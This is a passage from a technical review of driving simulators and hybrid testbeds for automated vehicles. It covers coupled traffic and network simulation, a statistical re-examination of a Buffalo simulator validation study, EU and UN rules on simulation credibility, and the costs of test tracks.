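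Nor is one collision every 8 km an estimate of risk on a real motorway. To estimate the risk, researchers would have to calculate

crashes per km = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + …

where f is how often each type of event happens per kilometre of real driving and p is the share of such events that end in a crash. If other drivers cut in dangerously once every 10,000 km and the software crashes in 1% of these cases, cut-ins cause one crash per million kilometres. Stress tests help to measure p. The value of f has to come from real traffic, and accident records alone cannot supply it because they omit the dangerous moments that ended well.

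The team later published the control code as a general tool in *Software Framework for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Nalic, Pandurevic and colleagues, 2021). The user writes one routine that selects vehicles near the test car and another that controls them. The framework handles the timing and returns control of the vehicles to Vissim at the end.

### Messages that arrive late or not at all

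A connected vehicle also acts on information it receives by radio. OpenCDA delivers every message intact, so it cannot show what happens when one is missing. A network simulator can, because it treats each vehicle as a moving radio, takes the vehicles' positions from the traffic simulator, and calculates which messages arrive and how long they take.

The results then have to return to the traffic simulator, because a driver who brakes in response to a warning changes the cars' positions and therefore the conditions for the next message. Hou and colleagues note that early studies fed recorded vehicle movements into a network simulator, so no driver could respond to a warning.

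A three-part simulator combines the network simulator ns-2, the traffic simulator Paramics and the Buffalo driving simulator. In one study, a panel showed drivers a recommended speed when they came within radio range of a traffic light. Compared with driving without this advice, average energy use fell by 9%, carbon monoxide by 18% and nitrogen oxides by 25%. The sample was small, and fuel savings ranged from 4% to 14% depending on how aggressively the person drove.

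In another study, which tested warnings, drivers passed 29 junctions, and at nine of them a car that should have stopped came out from behind buildings. Drivers reacted better and sooner when the software passed on only the most relevant warning than when it passed on several or none. Extra information can evidently make reactions worse, which a network simulator could not have shown without a driver. The Buffalo team was still calibrating the link between Paramics and ns-2, so both studies are better evidence about drivers than about radio conditions.

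FHWA's CDASim includes the driving software as well. It uses CARLA to simulate the vehicles and their surroundings, SUMO to simulate traffic, and ns-3, the successor to ns-2, to simulate radio messages. MOSAIC synchronizes the three simulators. CARMA Platform, the agency's open-source driving software, controls vehicles in CARLA, and a companion program, CARMA Streets, acts as roadside equipment such as a signal controller. Engineers can use CDASim to test what a car does at a junction when the signal's message arrives late.

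Such detail is not always worth the computing time. Xu and colleagues argue that deleting messages at random is enough to test whether lost messages make traffic unstable, and that a full ns-3 simulation would be much slower for little benefit. FHWA takes a similar view for studies with human drivers. Its planned message manager would limit the radio range and could delay, drop or corrupt messages without simulating the radio waves. This is sensible, given that the radio simulation was by far the slowest part of the Paderborn setup.

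Random deletion has a weakness, because real losses often come in bursts. Suppose a car sends ten messages a second and each has a 10% chance of getting lost. If the losses are independent, five losses in a row will occur only about once every three hours. A lorry that blocks the signal for half a second will cause the same gap every time. If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² during that half second, it slows by 4 m/s before the follower receives a message about it. Tests of closely spaced cars should therefore include bursts, which a simple message manager could produce as easily as single losses.

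### FHWA's design for its Highway Driving Simulator

CDASim has no driver's seat. FHWA's Highway Driving Simulator had a cab but no real automated driving software. For about eight years, researchers there had studied features such as lane keeping and cooperative cruise control by writing scripts that imitated them. Writing the scripts was slow and difficult because manufacturers keep their algorithms secret and the researchers had too little information about how the systems behave. Researchers could use Vissim to add automated vehicles to the surrounding traffic, but only by changing the settings of its driver models. No software existed to let an outside program drive the cab.

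In its May 2025 design, the agency proposes to use CARMA instead. CARMA is a research prototype, not a copy of any product on sale, but its code is open and the same software runs in real test vehicles. The team considered two ways to bring it in:

1. Build CARMA into ARCHER, the program that runs the driving simulator. ARCHER simulates what a driver experiences, so the team would have had to rework its physics and add simulated sensors, radio messages and a way for outside software to control vehicles.
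2. Connect the cab and its displays to CDASim, which already has most of these functions.

The team recommended the second option because it would probably be faster and cheaper. Its one serious drawback is that ARCHER and CDASim keep separate descriptions of the world. If a car is in the left lane in one and halfway across the line in the other, the driver and the software will react to different situations.

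The remedy is to keep a single master model on one platform, with the true state of every vehicle, pedestrian and traffic light. Each connected program reads what it needs, calculates the movement of its own vehicles and returns only those results. SUMO or Vissim could still move the ordinary traffic, and the cab would keep its existing vehicle model. The design also allows a direct connection from the cab to the screens in case the route through the master model is too slow. That connection would preserve the fast loop described earlier but introduce a small difference between the driver's view and the master model.

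When the cab is under automated control, CARMA would receive the car's position and a list of nearby objects from the cab's software. For the automated cars in the surrounding traffic, the platform could also supply camera, lidar and radar data. An object list seems adequate for the cab because the simulator is meant for studying people, but it would keep participants from experiencing the false alarms and missed objects from which real drivers learn when to distrust a system.

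A motor would turn the steering wheel to match CARMA's commands. If the driver grabbed the wheel or touched the brake, the cab would switch to manual control for the rest of the drive, because CARMA cannot resume partway through. Each drive would therefore yield only one takeover, so studying how people improve with practice would require many drives. CARMA's own display is meant for engineers, so researchers would also have to build one for ordinary drivers. They should design it carefully, since it may affect how quickly people take over.

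The document describes a plan and contains no experiments. When it was written, FHWA had not chosen the platform. CARLA was the obvious candidate because CDASim already uses it, but the team was unsure whether its graphics were good enough for the simulator's seven projectors. The alternatives included the commercial products rFpro and NVIDIA's DRIVE Sim.

### A person and an algorithm in the same seat

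*InterSim* (Jiang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), by a team led from Purdue University, presents a simpler desktop simulator in which either a person or an algorithm can drive the subject vehicle. It has a gaming steering wheel and detailed models of unusual junctions, based on the road agencies' drawings. The algorithm receives the same vehicle data that the simulator records for a person and controls the car through the same throttle, brake and steering commands. Because the road, the car and the measurements stay the same, comparing a person with an algorithm is much fairer than it would be using two separate simulators.

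In their eco-driving study, seven people each drove ten times through a junction with traffic lights, and an algorithm drove through it 70 times. There was no other traffic. The algorithm received the signal timings by simulated radio. Its rules resemble Braunschweig's. It keeps its speed if the car will arrive on green, adjusts the speed smoothly if that will help the car do so, and otherwise stops. The table gives averages over the 300 metres before the lights.

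| | People | Algorithm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy (kJ/km) | 3,183 | 2,308 | −27.5% |
| Carbon monoxide (g/km) | 4.79 | 2.84 | −40.7% |
| Carbon dioxide (g/km) | 228.8 | 165.9 | −27.5% |
| Nitrogen oxides (g/km) | 0.587 | 0.279 | −52.5% |

The saving is about 260 kJ per approach, roughly the energy in 8 millilitres of petrol. However, the algorithm both controlled the car more smoothly and had the signal timings in advance. A third group of trips, in which people saw a countdown, would separate the two effects. The Buffalo drivers who received speed advice saved 9%, which suggests that information alone achieves only part of the gain, although their route and car were different.

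The measured 300 metres also end at the lights. A driver who stops there uses a lot of energy to get moving again, which the measurements leave out, so the saving over the whole junction could be larger or smaller than 27.5%. With only seven participants, the measured saving also depends heavily on who took part.

InterSim generates traffic with its own scripts rather than a traffic simulator. Cars follow fixed paths and use virtual beams to detect obstacles and keep their distance. The scripted traffic did not matter in the eco-driving study, where the road was empty, but it did in a second study by Jiang and colleagues, which compared two ways to turn left from a side road. Drivers cross the main road directly at a standard junction, while at a Reduced Conflict Intersection they turn right, move across the lanes and make a U-turn.

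Seven people drove both layouts at five traffic levels. The researchers measured the post-encroachment time, the time between one vehicle leaving a patch of road and the next one entering it. They counted only times below five seconds. The table shows how many of these were shorter than 1.5 seconds.

| Nominal vehicles per lane per hour | 200 | 400 | 600 | 800 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced Conflict Intersection | 0% | 36% | 50% | 48% | 60% |
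| Standard junction | 20% | 25% | 18% | 52% | 77% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the new layout is safer in heavy traffic but less safe in moderate traffic, where drivers accept short gaps on their way to the U-turn. The evidence is stronger for the moderate-traffic finding. Most of the percentages are consistent with samples of only 20 to 27 encounters. With samples of that size, the difference at 600 vehicles is more than twice its standard error, while the difference at 1,000 is little more than one.

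The heaviest traffic would have been about 670 vehicles per lane per hour instead of 1,000, because InterSim's formula for the flow includes the cars' speed divided by 30 m/s, and the scripted cars drove at 20 m/s. The script also set the spacing between cars, with a minimum of two seconds plus some variation, and so determined which gaps the participants could choose from. On a real main road, traffic lights upstream would bunch the cars together and leave longer gaps between the groups. A driver waiting to turn left might wait for one of these longer gaps.

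## Whether people drive in the simulator as they do on the road

The people who drove through InterSim's unusual junctions often accepted short gaps on their way to the U-turn. A road designer can use that finding only if drivers would accept similar gaps on a real road, where a misjudgement could injure them. Researchers call the match between simulated and real driving "validity", and they distinguish absolute validity from relative validity.

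A simulator has absolute validity for a measure if the measure has about the same value in the simulator as on the road. For example, drivers might need 80 metres to stop from 30 mph in both. It has relative validity if a change of conditions shifts the measure in the same direction, and by a similar amount, in both. Suppose narrower lanes lower the average speed from 90 to 80 km/h on a real road, and from 97 to 87 km/h in the simulator. Both averages in the simulator are 7 km/h too high, but the narrower lanes lower the speed by 10 km/h, as they do on the road.

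Speed measurements with only relative validity are enough for deciding whether to narrow the lanes, but not for deciding how long a slip road should be, because that length depends on how fast people actually drive.

Validity can also differ between measures, so a simulator can't always be called valid or invalid as a whole. In a simulated copy of a real road tunnel, 15 people drove a car and 20 professional drivers drove a heavy truck. For the trucks, lane position had absolute validity, but speed had only relative validity and was always lower than in the real tunnel. For the cars, speed had absolute validity and lane position had only relative validity. Klüver, Herrigel and colleagues (2016) assessed both kinds of validity for five driving simulators at the carmaker Daimler, using five functions of an in-vehicle system. A good result there would apply to operating such a system while driving,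 not to merging.

### The Buffalo road test

In 2014 Hou and colleagues knew of no earlier comprehensive validation of a coupled simulator, so they compared driving in theirs with driving on the roads it represents. Fifteen students and staff, 11 men and 4 women aged 21 to 39, drove their own cars along 2.5 miles of Bailey Avenue and Millersport Highway, through ten signalised junctions. Each drove the route twice in each direction during the weekday rush hour. A device plugged into the car recorded its speed every second, and an observer gave directions and counted lane changes.

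The same 15 people then made the same four runs in the simulator. To make the traffic comparable, the researchers had counted the turning vehicles at all ten junctions and copied the exact signal timings into Paramics. The table shows the average travel times, with standard deviations in brackets.

| | Road | Simulator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southbound, 30 runs each | 527.7 s (60.6) | 484.3 s (65.6) | 43.4 s, or 8.2% |
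| Northbound, 30 runs each | 480.0 s (52.7) | 461.2 s (50.0) | 18.8 s, or 3.9% |

Participants drove faster on average in the simulator than on the road in all four courses, by 3.5% to 8.8%. Hou and colleagues suggest that people feel less at risk in a simulator, and they cite earlier studies by Bella and Törnros with similar results. Practice is another possible reason, since the participants had already driven the route four times on the road.

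The traffic may matter more than either. At a steady 35 mph the route would take 257 seconds, so lights and slower vehicles accounted for about half the time of each road trip. One red light more or less could explain much of the 43-second difference, even if people drove the same way.

Hou and colleagues also note that the southbound trip took longer than the northbound one in both settings, as relative validity requires. The difference was 48 seconds on the road and only 23 in the simulator, but the runs varied so much that chance could easily account for the mismatch.

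### Re-examining the travel times

Hou and colleagues concluded from a t-test that the average times did not differ significantly. The test divides the difference between two averages by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance. For the southbound runs,

t = (527.7 − 484.3)/√(60.6²/30 + 65.6²/30) = 43.4/16.3 ≈ 2.66

With 30 runs in each group, a difference is significant at the 5% level if t exceeds about 2.00, and at the 1% level if it exceeds about 2.66. The southbound difference is significant at 5% and borderline at 1%. The northbound difference, with a t of 1.42, is not significant at either level.

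The researchers used the 1% significance level southbound and the 5% level northbound. If they had used 5% for both, they would have had to report a difference southbound. A stricter level normally guards against claiming an effect too readily, but the researchers hoped to find no difference, so it made their hoped-for result easier to get.

Even the northbound result does not show that the times are equal. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 8 seconds slower in the simulator to 45 seconds faster, so the data are compatible with no difference and with a 9% difference. A small enough experiment will nearly always fail to find a difference, even if the simulator is poor.

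An equivalence test avoids this problem. Researchers decide beforehand how large a difference they can tolerate, then test whether the true difference is smaller. In the usual version, the 90% confidence interval must lie entirely within the tolerated range. With a tolerance of 10% of the road time, the northbound runs would pass, because their interval extends to 41 seconds and the limit is 48, but the southbound runs would fail, because theirs extends to 71 seconds and the limit is 53. With a tolerance of 5%, both would fail.

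These calculations treat the 30 runs as independent, but they came from 15 people who each drove twice. Someone who drives slowly will probably do so both times, so a second run adds less information than a new driver would. The test also ignores that the same people drove in both settings. A paired test would subtract each driver's average time in the simulator from their average on the road and use the 15 differences. A driver who is slow in both settings would no longer add to the variation.

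Counting repeated runs as new drivers tends to overstate the evidence for a difference, while ignoring the pairing tends to understate it. Which effect is larger depends on how consistently each person drove, and that can't be determined from the published averages. The table shows what a paired test of the southbound runs would give under three assumptions.

| Assumption | Standard deviation of the 15 differences | t | Two-sided p |
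|---|---|---|---|
| Two runs by one driver are no more alike than runs by different drivers | 63 s | 2.66 | 0.02 |
| Half the variance comes from habits that drivers keep in both settings | 45 s | 3.76 | 0.002 |
| Drivers repeat their times exactly within a setting, but their road times do not predict their simulator times | 89 s | 1.88 | 0.08 |

Only the last assumption, which is extreme, makes the difference non-significant at 5%. Southbound driving was probably faster in the simulator, but the test does not show whether the drivers or the traffic caused the difference.

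### Braking, lane changes and emissions

The drivers' acceleration and braking matched much better. To reach 30 mph from a standstill, they needed an average of 91 metres on the road and 93 in the simulator. To stop from 30 mph, they needed about 81 metres in both, a difference of 0.6%.

Hou and colleagues compared only smooth manoeuvres, leaving out any that a vehicle ahead might have interrupted. This selection makes the distances easier to compare, but it excludes the moments when the coupled traffic matters most. The stops were also gentle. Stopping from 30 mph in 81 metres takes an average deceleration of 1.1 m/s², while emergency braking can reach 8 m/s².

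The paper shows one driver's individual stops, which match less well. From the same starting speed, this driver took 7 to 26 seconds to stop on the road and 4 to 20 seconds in the simulator. In the quickest stops, average braking was therefore 75% harder in the simulator. The researchers suspect the cause was the projectors' limited resolution, which meant that drivers had to be closer to make out the traffic lights.

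Most participants made about as many lane changes in the simulator as on the road, with a difference of no more than three over ten miles of driving in each. A difference of three matters more for someone who changes lanes five times than for someone who does so twenty times. Drivers 1 and 4 differed by much more, and Hou and colleagues could not explain why.

For emissions, the researchers fed the recorded speeds into MOVES, a model from the US Environmental Protection Agency. They did not measure any exhaust, so the comparison is really between speed patterns. The estimates were similar for most people, with two exceptions:

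- Driver 4's road trips produced 25.9% more nitrogen oxides and 35.9% more carbon monoxide than the simulated ones. This person most often drove at 40 mph on the road and reached 50, but most often drove at 35 mph in the simulator and never exceeded 40.
- Driver 6's road trips produced 37.4% less carbon monoxide than the simulated ones, because this person drove more cautiously on the road.

Driver 4's behavior fits poorly with the idea that people take more risks in a simulator. The two drivers' deviations partly cancel in the average, which makes simulator driving look closer to road driving than it was for either of them. This may matter little with 15 participants, but in an experiment with two drivers, like Riverside's, someone like driver 4 would be half the sample.

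These deviations are larger than some of the effects researchers want to measure. In the Buffalo team's study of speed advice, carbon monoxide fell by 18%. That figure could still be right if each driver's deviation is the same with and without advice. The validation did not test this, which would have required deliberately changing the conditions and checking whether drivers responded the same way in the simulator and on the road.

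### What reviews of other simulators found

The evidence on driving simulators in general is more extensive but less reassuring. *Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies* (Wynne, Beanland and Salmon, 2019) covers 44 studies that directly compared simulated driving with driving on a road, using measures such as average speed, lane position and number of driving errors. The simulator achieved absolute or relative validity in about half of the studies, and the results were not valid in a third.

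Even "about half" may be too high. If a study treats the lack of a significant difference as proof of validity, as the Buffalo study did, a small sample makes the simulator more likely to be judged valid.

Wynne and colleagues also found no simple relationship between a simulator's realism and its validity. Buffalo's car body and moving platform alone therefore don't show that its simulator is valid, and Riverside's could be valid despite its gaming wheel. An engineer with a limited budget may do better to spend some of it on comparing simulator driving with road driving than to spend all of it on a more realistic cab.

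The review found that studies also define "real-world driving" inconsistently. In Buffalo, an observer sat beside the driver during the road test. If that made people drive more carefully than usual, the road times were longer than normal, and the simulator may be closer to everyday driving than the comparison suggests.

### Risk, motion and motorway speeds

Hou and colleagues cite Gelau and others, who argue that simulator studies need an outside incentive because participants feel neither time pressure nor danger. The Buffalo team offered none because they wanted to study everyday driving. That seems reasonable for a commute along a congested street. At a merge, fear of a crash is one of the main reasons to reject a gap, so the 1.55-second gaps that older drivers accepted among simulated CAVs may be shorter than they would accept on a motorway. A bonus for arriving early and a fine for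 crashing would put participants' money at stake, but no fine is as serious as a real crash.

The missing sense of motion is easier to quantify. To imitate a steady deceleration a in full, the platform has to tilt the cab forward by an angle θ that satisfies

sin θ = a/g

where g is 9.8 m/s². Buffalo's average stop would need about 6 degrees and an emergency stop about 55. A driver would hardly mistake the second for braking, so the software has to scale it down. Participants may then brake too hard because they feel too little, and good agreement in gentle stops does not rule this out.

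The Buffalo drivers averaged less than 20 mph, so their results are weak evidence about motorway driving, where people judge vehicles much further away. The simulator's screens are each 1,400 pixels wide and surround the driver like the sides of a hexagon. On these screens, a car 1.8 metres wide and 100 metres away appears about 22 pixels wide. If the driver closes on it at 5 m/s, it grows by only about one pixel in the first second, whereas on a real road the driver could see it grow continuously. Participants in a simulator may therefore be late to notice that a car ahead is slower, even if they feel as much at risk as on the road.

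Participants' expectations are also a problem in studies of taking back control from automation. A participant in a half-hour experiment suspects that something will happen, whereas a commuter may have used the system for months without a request to take over. The participant will therefore probably react faster than on the road, but may react more slowly because a crash would do no harm. Researchers could still compare two warning sounds if these errors affect both equally. Designing a car around the number of seconds drivers need in the simulator is much riskier.

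### How simulator sickness can bias results

Participants who feel ill may leave an experiment, and they may drive differently from those who stay. Suppose 40 people start a merging study and ten drop out because they feel ill. If the remaining 30 accept gaps of 3 seconds on average, and the ten would have waited for gaps of 5 seconds, the measured average will be 3 seconds, when the average for all 40 would have been 3.5.

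The bias is worse when more people drop out of one condition than another. Stop-and-go traffic involves more braking than smooth traffic among CAVs, so it may make more people ill. If separate groups drive in the two kinds of traffic, those who finish in the stop-and-go group will be unusually resistant to sickness, so the groups will no longer be comparable. If the same people drive in both, some will already feel ill when they start the second drive. Varying the order spreads this effect over both conditions but does not remove it.

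People who feel queasy but stay in the study may also drive differently. They might brake gently, turn slowly and look in the mirrors less often, and a researcher could mistake the gentle braking for trust in the surrounding automated cars. Studies should therefore report when people dropped out and how ill the others felt.

Researchers sometimes want to measure sickness itself, for example among passengers who read while an automated car drives. In a comparison between a real car and a simulator, people who were not watching the road began to feel sick after similar times in both, and driving style had a similar effect. Symptoms were milder in the simulator, which the researchers attribute to its scaled-down motion. The simulator could therefore help engineers choose the more comfortable driving style, but it would underestimate how sick passengers become.

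### When the driver and the traffic are both wrong

A coupled simulation can be wrong because the participant drives differently from how they would on the road, or because the simulated cars behave differently from real ones. Each error can also affect the other. A simple model shows how. Let D be the error in the participant's speed and T the error in the speed of the surrounding traffic:

D = d + pT

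T = t + qD

Here d is the error the participant would make in perfectly realistic traffic, and t is the error the traffic would have around a perfectly realistic driver. The constants p and q set how strongly each responds to the other. Solving for D gives

D = (d + pt)/(1 − pq)

Suppose p = 0.5 and q = 0.4, and the participant alone would drive 2 km/h too fast and the traffic alone 3 km/h too fast. When the two interact, the participant drives 4.4 km/h too fast and the traffic 4.8 km/h too fast.

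The errors can also cancel out. If the traffic alone would be 4 km/h too slow, D is zero and the participant's speed matches the speed on the road. Correcting the traffic model would then make the participant drive too fast, so the correction would seem to have made the simulator worse.

Similarly, feeling safe in front of a screen may lead participants to accept shorter gaps at a merge, while the Intelligent Driver Model's exaggerated braking may lead them to wait for longer ones. The average gap might then look realistic only because the two errors offset each other.

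Buffalo's travel times mix both kinds of error. Letting Paramics drive the subject vehicle along the same route would help separate them. If the vehicle still finished about 43 seconds earlier than the real cars, the most likely cause would be the simulated traffic or signals. It would also help to compare drivers on the road and in the simulator in similar situations, such as when they approach a slower car at the same distance and speed.

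Researchers could also surround the participant with a recording of real traffic. This removes most errors in how the other cars move, as long as the participant only follows them. At a merge, recorded traffic has the same problem as scripted traffic, because the cars cannot make room for the participant.

### What regulators require

A manufacturer that wants EU approval for a fully automated vehicle has to comply with Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the manufacturer can use simulation as evidence only if it demonstrates that the simulation is credible. Among other things, it has to:

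- describe the purpose, assumptions and limits of the simulation, and justify how much it may differ from reality
- check the code and estimate numerical errors
- identify the parameters that affect the results most
- compare the results with real measurements, using thresholds set during the earlier analysis
- estimate the total uncertainty and add safety margins where necessary
- show that the people who validate and use the simulation are competent.

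The manufacturer records all this in a "simulation handbook" and stores every software version it used to produce evidence. The approval authority assesses the documents and may carry out its own physical tests.

The regulation sets no general limit on the difference between simulation and reality. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, explains in its guidance that simulations vary too much for one set of thresholds. It also considers validation insufficient by itself, because validation studies cover a limited range of situations and real data are hard to obtain. Setting a threshold in advance and justifying it is close to what an equivalence test requires. For such a test, the Buffalo researchers would have needed to state an acceptable difference in travel time before the first drive.

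The rules define "driver-in-the-loop" testing, which typically uses a driving simulator to test how people interact with automation, but the credibility section sets no separate requirements for it. That section suggests validating the sensors, the vehicle and the environment, including interaction between road users. A traffic simulator falls under the environment. The section does not suggest checking that participants drive as they would on the road.

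If a model contains random elements, the manufacturer must be able to repeat a run exactly, a requirement that hardly suits human drivers. Engineers can restart SUMO with the same random numbers, but a person will not drive the same way twice. Replaying the person's recorded steering and pedal movements would repeat the run, but the recorded driver could not respond to changes in the software under test.

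The omission is understandable in rules for vehicles that need no driver. Human behaviour matters more for driver control assistance systems, which the driver must supervise at all times. The UN regulation on these systems has its own annex on the credibility of virtual testing.

In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the EU rules to add requirements for automated valet parking, but it did not change the section on credibility.

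The UN's vehicle standards forum approved new rules on automated driving systems in June, but they are not yet in force. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. They include a global technical regulation, which countries can adopt into their own law, and UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026), Regulation No. 185 will count as adopted and take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of these countries object within six months of 30 July 2026.

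Under the draft global regulation, manufacturers would combine simulation with track and road tests, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley. Authorities would judge whether the simulation was suitable and could demand demonstrations, audits or more tests. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that manufacturers would also have to show that their track and road tests are credible. This requirement is sensible because a road test with an observer in the car can also be unrepresentative.

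London writes in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* that the draft ties the necessary quality of a simulation to the risk involved, without prescribing a level of realism. London works for the simulator company rFpro, which benefits from such rules. Under the draft, a company has to document the accuracy of its simulated environment, objects and sensors. London mentions systems that monitor drivers, but not whether people drive in a simulator as they would on the road.

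Guidance on the UN rules could clarify what counts as evidence from people in a simulator. A draft was due for revision in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs also reports that separate talks on replacing physical tests with virtual ones in other vehicle regulations have not yet settled the levels of credibility or the safety margins.

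Participants' behaviour can affect an approval even if the authority never assesses it directly. Zhou and colleagues used data from 72 people in a driving simulator to calibrate car-following models. If participants in such a study follow 10% more closely than they would on the road because they feel safe, the cars in a traffic model based on them will do the same, and a manufacturer might then test its software in that traffic. The EU rules require the manufacturer to document how it calibrated its models and which data it used to validate them, so an authority could at least ask whether the models had been checked against driving on real roads.

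## Costs and limits compared with test tracks and public roads

The EU and UN rules require manufacturers to support their simulations with physical tests, on a closed track or on public roads. Testers can also combine simulation with physical testing by driving a real car on an empty track while it reacts to simulated traffic. The right setting for a study depends mostly on how dangerous and how common the situation is.

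### One cut-in in four settings

Suppose engineers want to know how an automated car copes when another car cuts in ten metres ahead of it.

In a coupled simulation, researchers can start a cut-in from the same positions every time and let it end in a crash. They can record every speed and distance without installing instruments. The driving software is real, but a model calculates how the car brakes.

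On a test track with virtual traffic, the brakes, tyres and road surface are also real. A collision with a virtual car harms nobody, but someone still has to be ready to stop the real car before it leaves the road.

In track tests with physical traffic, a second car or a dummy on a robotic platform cuts in front of the test car, giving its sensors a real object to detect. Professional drivers can rehearse the manoeuvre but cannot repeat it exactly, and tests that risk a crash are too dangerous for them. Soft dummies allow riskier tests, but running many dummies at once is difficult.

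On public roads, engineers have to wait for another driver to cut in, and they cannot control the gap. But they learn how often drivers cut in, which they cannot learn in a simulator or on a test track.

| | Coupled simulation | Real car, virtual traffic | Track with real traffic | Public road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is real | The driver or the software | The driver or software, the car and the track | The same, plus a few other cars or dummies | Everything |
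| What testers can repeat | Starting positions, traffic demand and signals | The same, but not the weather or the car's exact path | Rehearsed manoeuvres, approximately | The route and the time of day |
| Acceptable danger | Any crash | Crashes with virtual road users | Impacts with soft dummies | None that the testers create |
| What it measures best | Gaps, choices and reactions | Braking, steering and fuel use | Detection of real objects | How often events and crashes happen |

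Dong and colleagues, who built the Tsinghua testbed with miniature cars, rate SUMO and CARLA high for both affordability and reproducibility, and rate Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, low for both. However, they class Mcity as purely physical, although it can now add virtual cars to its streets.

### How a real car drives among simulated traffic

Quan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Hybrid Digital Twin Platform for Connected and Automated Vehicle Validation*, connect a real car to CARLA and SUMO. Their system works as follows:

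1. Before the test, the team drives the car around the site to build a lidar map. During the test, the car finds its position by matching new lidar readings to this map.
2. Ten times a second, the car sends its position, heading, speed and rate of turn by radio to a roadside unit, which passes them to a workstation.
3. The workstation moves a "shadow vehicle", a virtual copy of the car, to the matching place in the simulation, where it can interact with the simulated traffic.
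4. Driving software or a remote driver decides how the car should steer, accelerate or brake.
5. The workstation sends these commands back by radio, and a program in the car converts them into the messages that operate its steering and brakes.
6. The car responds as its weight and tyres allow, and reports its new position.

The simulator always follows the real car. The team rejected the opposite arrangement, in which the real car copies a virtual one, because a virtual car can change speed or direction more abruptly than a real car can.

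The data take up to 50 milliseconds to arrive, during which a car at 14 m/s (50 km/h) travels 0.7 metres. It travels another 1.4 metres before the next report. The workstation fills these gaps by assuming that the car keeps its speed v and its rate of turn ω. After t seconds, a car that started at (x, y) with heading θ will be at

x′ = x + (v/ω)[sin(θ + ωt) − sin θ]

y′ = y − (v/ω)[cos(θ + ωt) − cos θ]

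This avoids the twitching on bends that straight-line extrapolation causes.

The shadow vehicle was 0.8 to 3.6 cm from the car's reported position at eight moments, one second apart. That is accurate enough for almost any traffic test, but the reported position is the car's own estimate. An error in the lidar matching would shift both positions equally, so the comparison would not reveal it. Quan and colleagues measured the delays under ideal conditions and have not yet tested driving functions such as emergency braking.

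### Crashes with virtual cars at Mcity

At Mcity, the driving software runs in the car. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, fitted a Lincoln MKZ with the open-source software Autoware.Universe. They sent it around the empty track while a simulation, synchronised with the real traffic lights, supplied the other cars. In one run, the Lincoln entered a junction on green just as a virtual car ran the red light. The Lincoln slowed but still hit the virtual car, which would have been a serious accident with two real cars.

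The software received the virtual cars' exact positions, so the crash points to a fault in planning or control rather than in detection. To test detection too, Mcity can insert the virtual cars into the test car's camera images. According to Automotive Testing Technology International, the developer Waabi alters a real vehicle's sensor readings while the vehicle is driving, so that a simulated child can run out from behind a parked car.

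Liu and colleagues also tested a Tesla Model 3 running the company's Full Self-Driving software, version 12.5.5. For safety, they used a dummy car and a dummy child, both carried on robotic platforms. The dummy car turned left across the Tesla's path, and the dummy child crossed the road where there was no crossing. The Tesla drove at about 20 mph and avoided a collision in all ten trials. But ten trials are few, and software that failed a quarter of such cases would still pass ten in a row about 6% of the time.

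*Flexible Architecture for Testing Connected Vehicles in Realistic Traffic* (Buller, Chase and colleagues, 2023) describes test cars that exchanged radio messages with virtual ones at highway speeds. This let the team test cooperative driving in congestion without paying for many cars or risking a pile-up. TRB's *Development of an Integrated Augmented Reality Testing Environment* describes a plan to surround real cars at the American Center for Mobility, a larger test site near Detroit, with virtual traffic that occasionally makes dangerous moves. The centre has also recorded traffic along a Detroit shuttle route to find situations worth testing, according to its *Data-Driven ADS Testing at ACM Showcases Real On-Road Scenarios*.

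A vulnerable road user can also take part. *Evaluating Interactions between Automated Vehicles and Cyclists* describes a 2025 experiment in which a real automated vehicle and a real cyclist each stayed on a test bench and met on a virtual street. The vehicle's paths were consistent with those on a proving ground. This supports using the benches to test the vehicle, but it does not show that the cyclist behaved as they would on a real street.

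### Measuring real fuel

The Buffalo team estimated its drivers' emissions with a model. With a real car, researchers can measure fuel use directly, but they have to control for the weather and the slope of the track. In *Energy-Efficient Driving in Connected Corridors via Minimum Principle Control* (2022), a computer in the test car simulated the surrounding vehicles and junctions. The direction of travel alone changed fuel economy by 2–3%, which could have hidden a real saving of 2% or produced a false one, so the researchers drove every test both ways and averaged the results. They also kept the engine warm between tests.

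A cheaper option is to use a real engine instead of a whole car. *Hardware-in-the-loop testbed for evaluating connected vehicle applications* (Mohd Zulkefli, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2017) describes a laboratory engine connected to Vissim over the internet. Every 200 milliseconds, Vissim sent the speed of one simulated car and the road conditions, and a braking device loaded the engine as if it were driving that car. The fuel meter had an uncertainty of 0.1%, and the laboratory had room for precise exhaust instruments that would not fit in a small car. The testbed is suitable for comparing two ways to approach a traffic light, although the rest of the car is still simulated.

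### What simulators and tracks cost

Simulator prices vary widely. The University of Memphis' *U. Memphis Driving Simulator* lists the consumer gaming parts that students used to build a low-cost working simulator. A 2017 blog post from Research Simulators gives rough, now dated price ranges of €15,000 to €75,000 for mid-range models with real car controls, and up to €1 million for models with large screens and often a motion platform.

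On an undated price list, the manufacturer FORUM8 charges $72,000 before shipping for a platform that moves in three ways and carries 500 kg. FORUM8 also rents out a simulator with part of a car cabin and three 42-inch screens. Renting it costs $2,500 for one day or $9,090 for one month, and each additional period costs less.

Track prices are easier to find. The table shows Mcity's rates from November 2025, as listed in *How to schedule time on the test track*. Universities and government agencies pay the member rate.

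| | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Whole track, per day | $4,506 | $8,652 |
| Mcity vehicle, per day | $918 | $1,760 |
| Driver or technician, per hour | $85 | $163 |

In November 2022, Mcity charged outside universities $3,127 a day for its track and $537 for a vehicle (Mcity, 2022). It now charges them 44% more for the track and 71% more for a vehicle.

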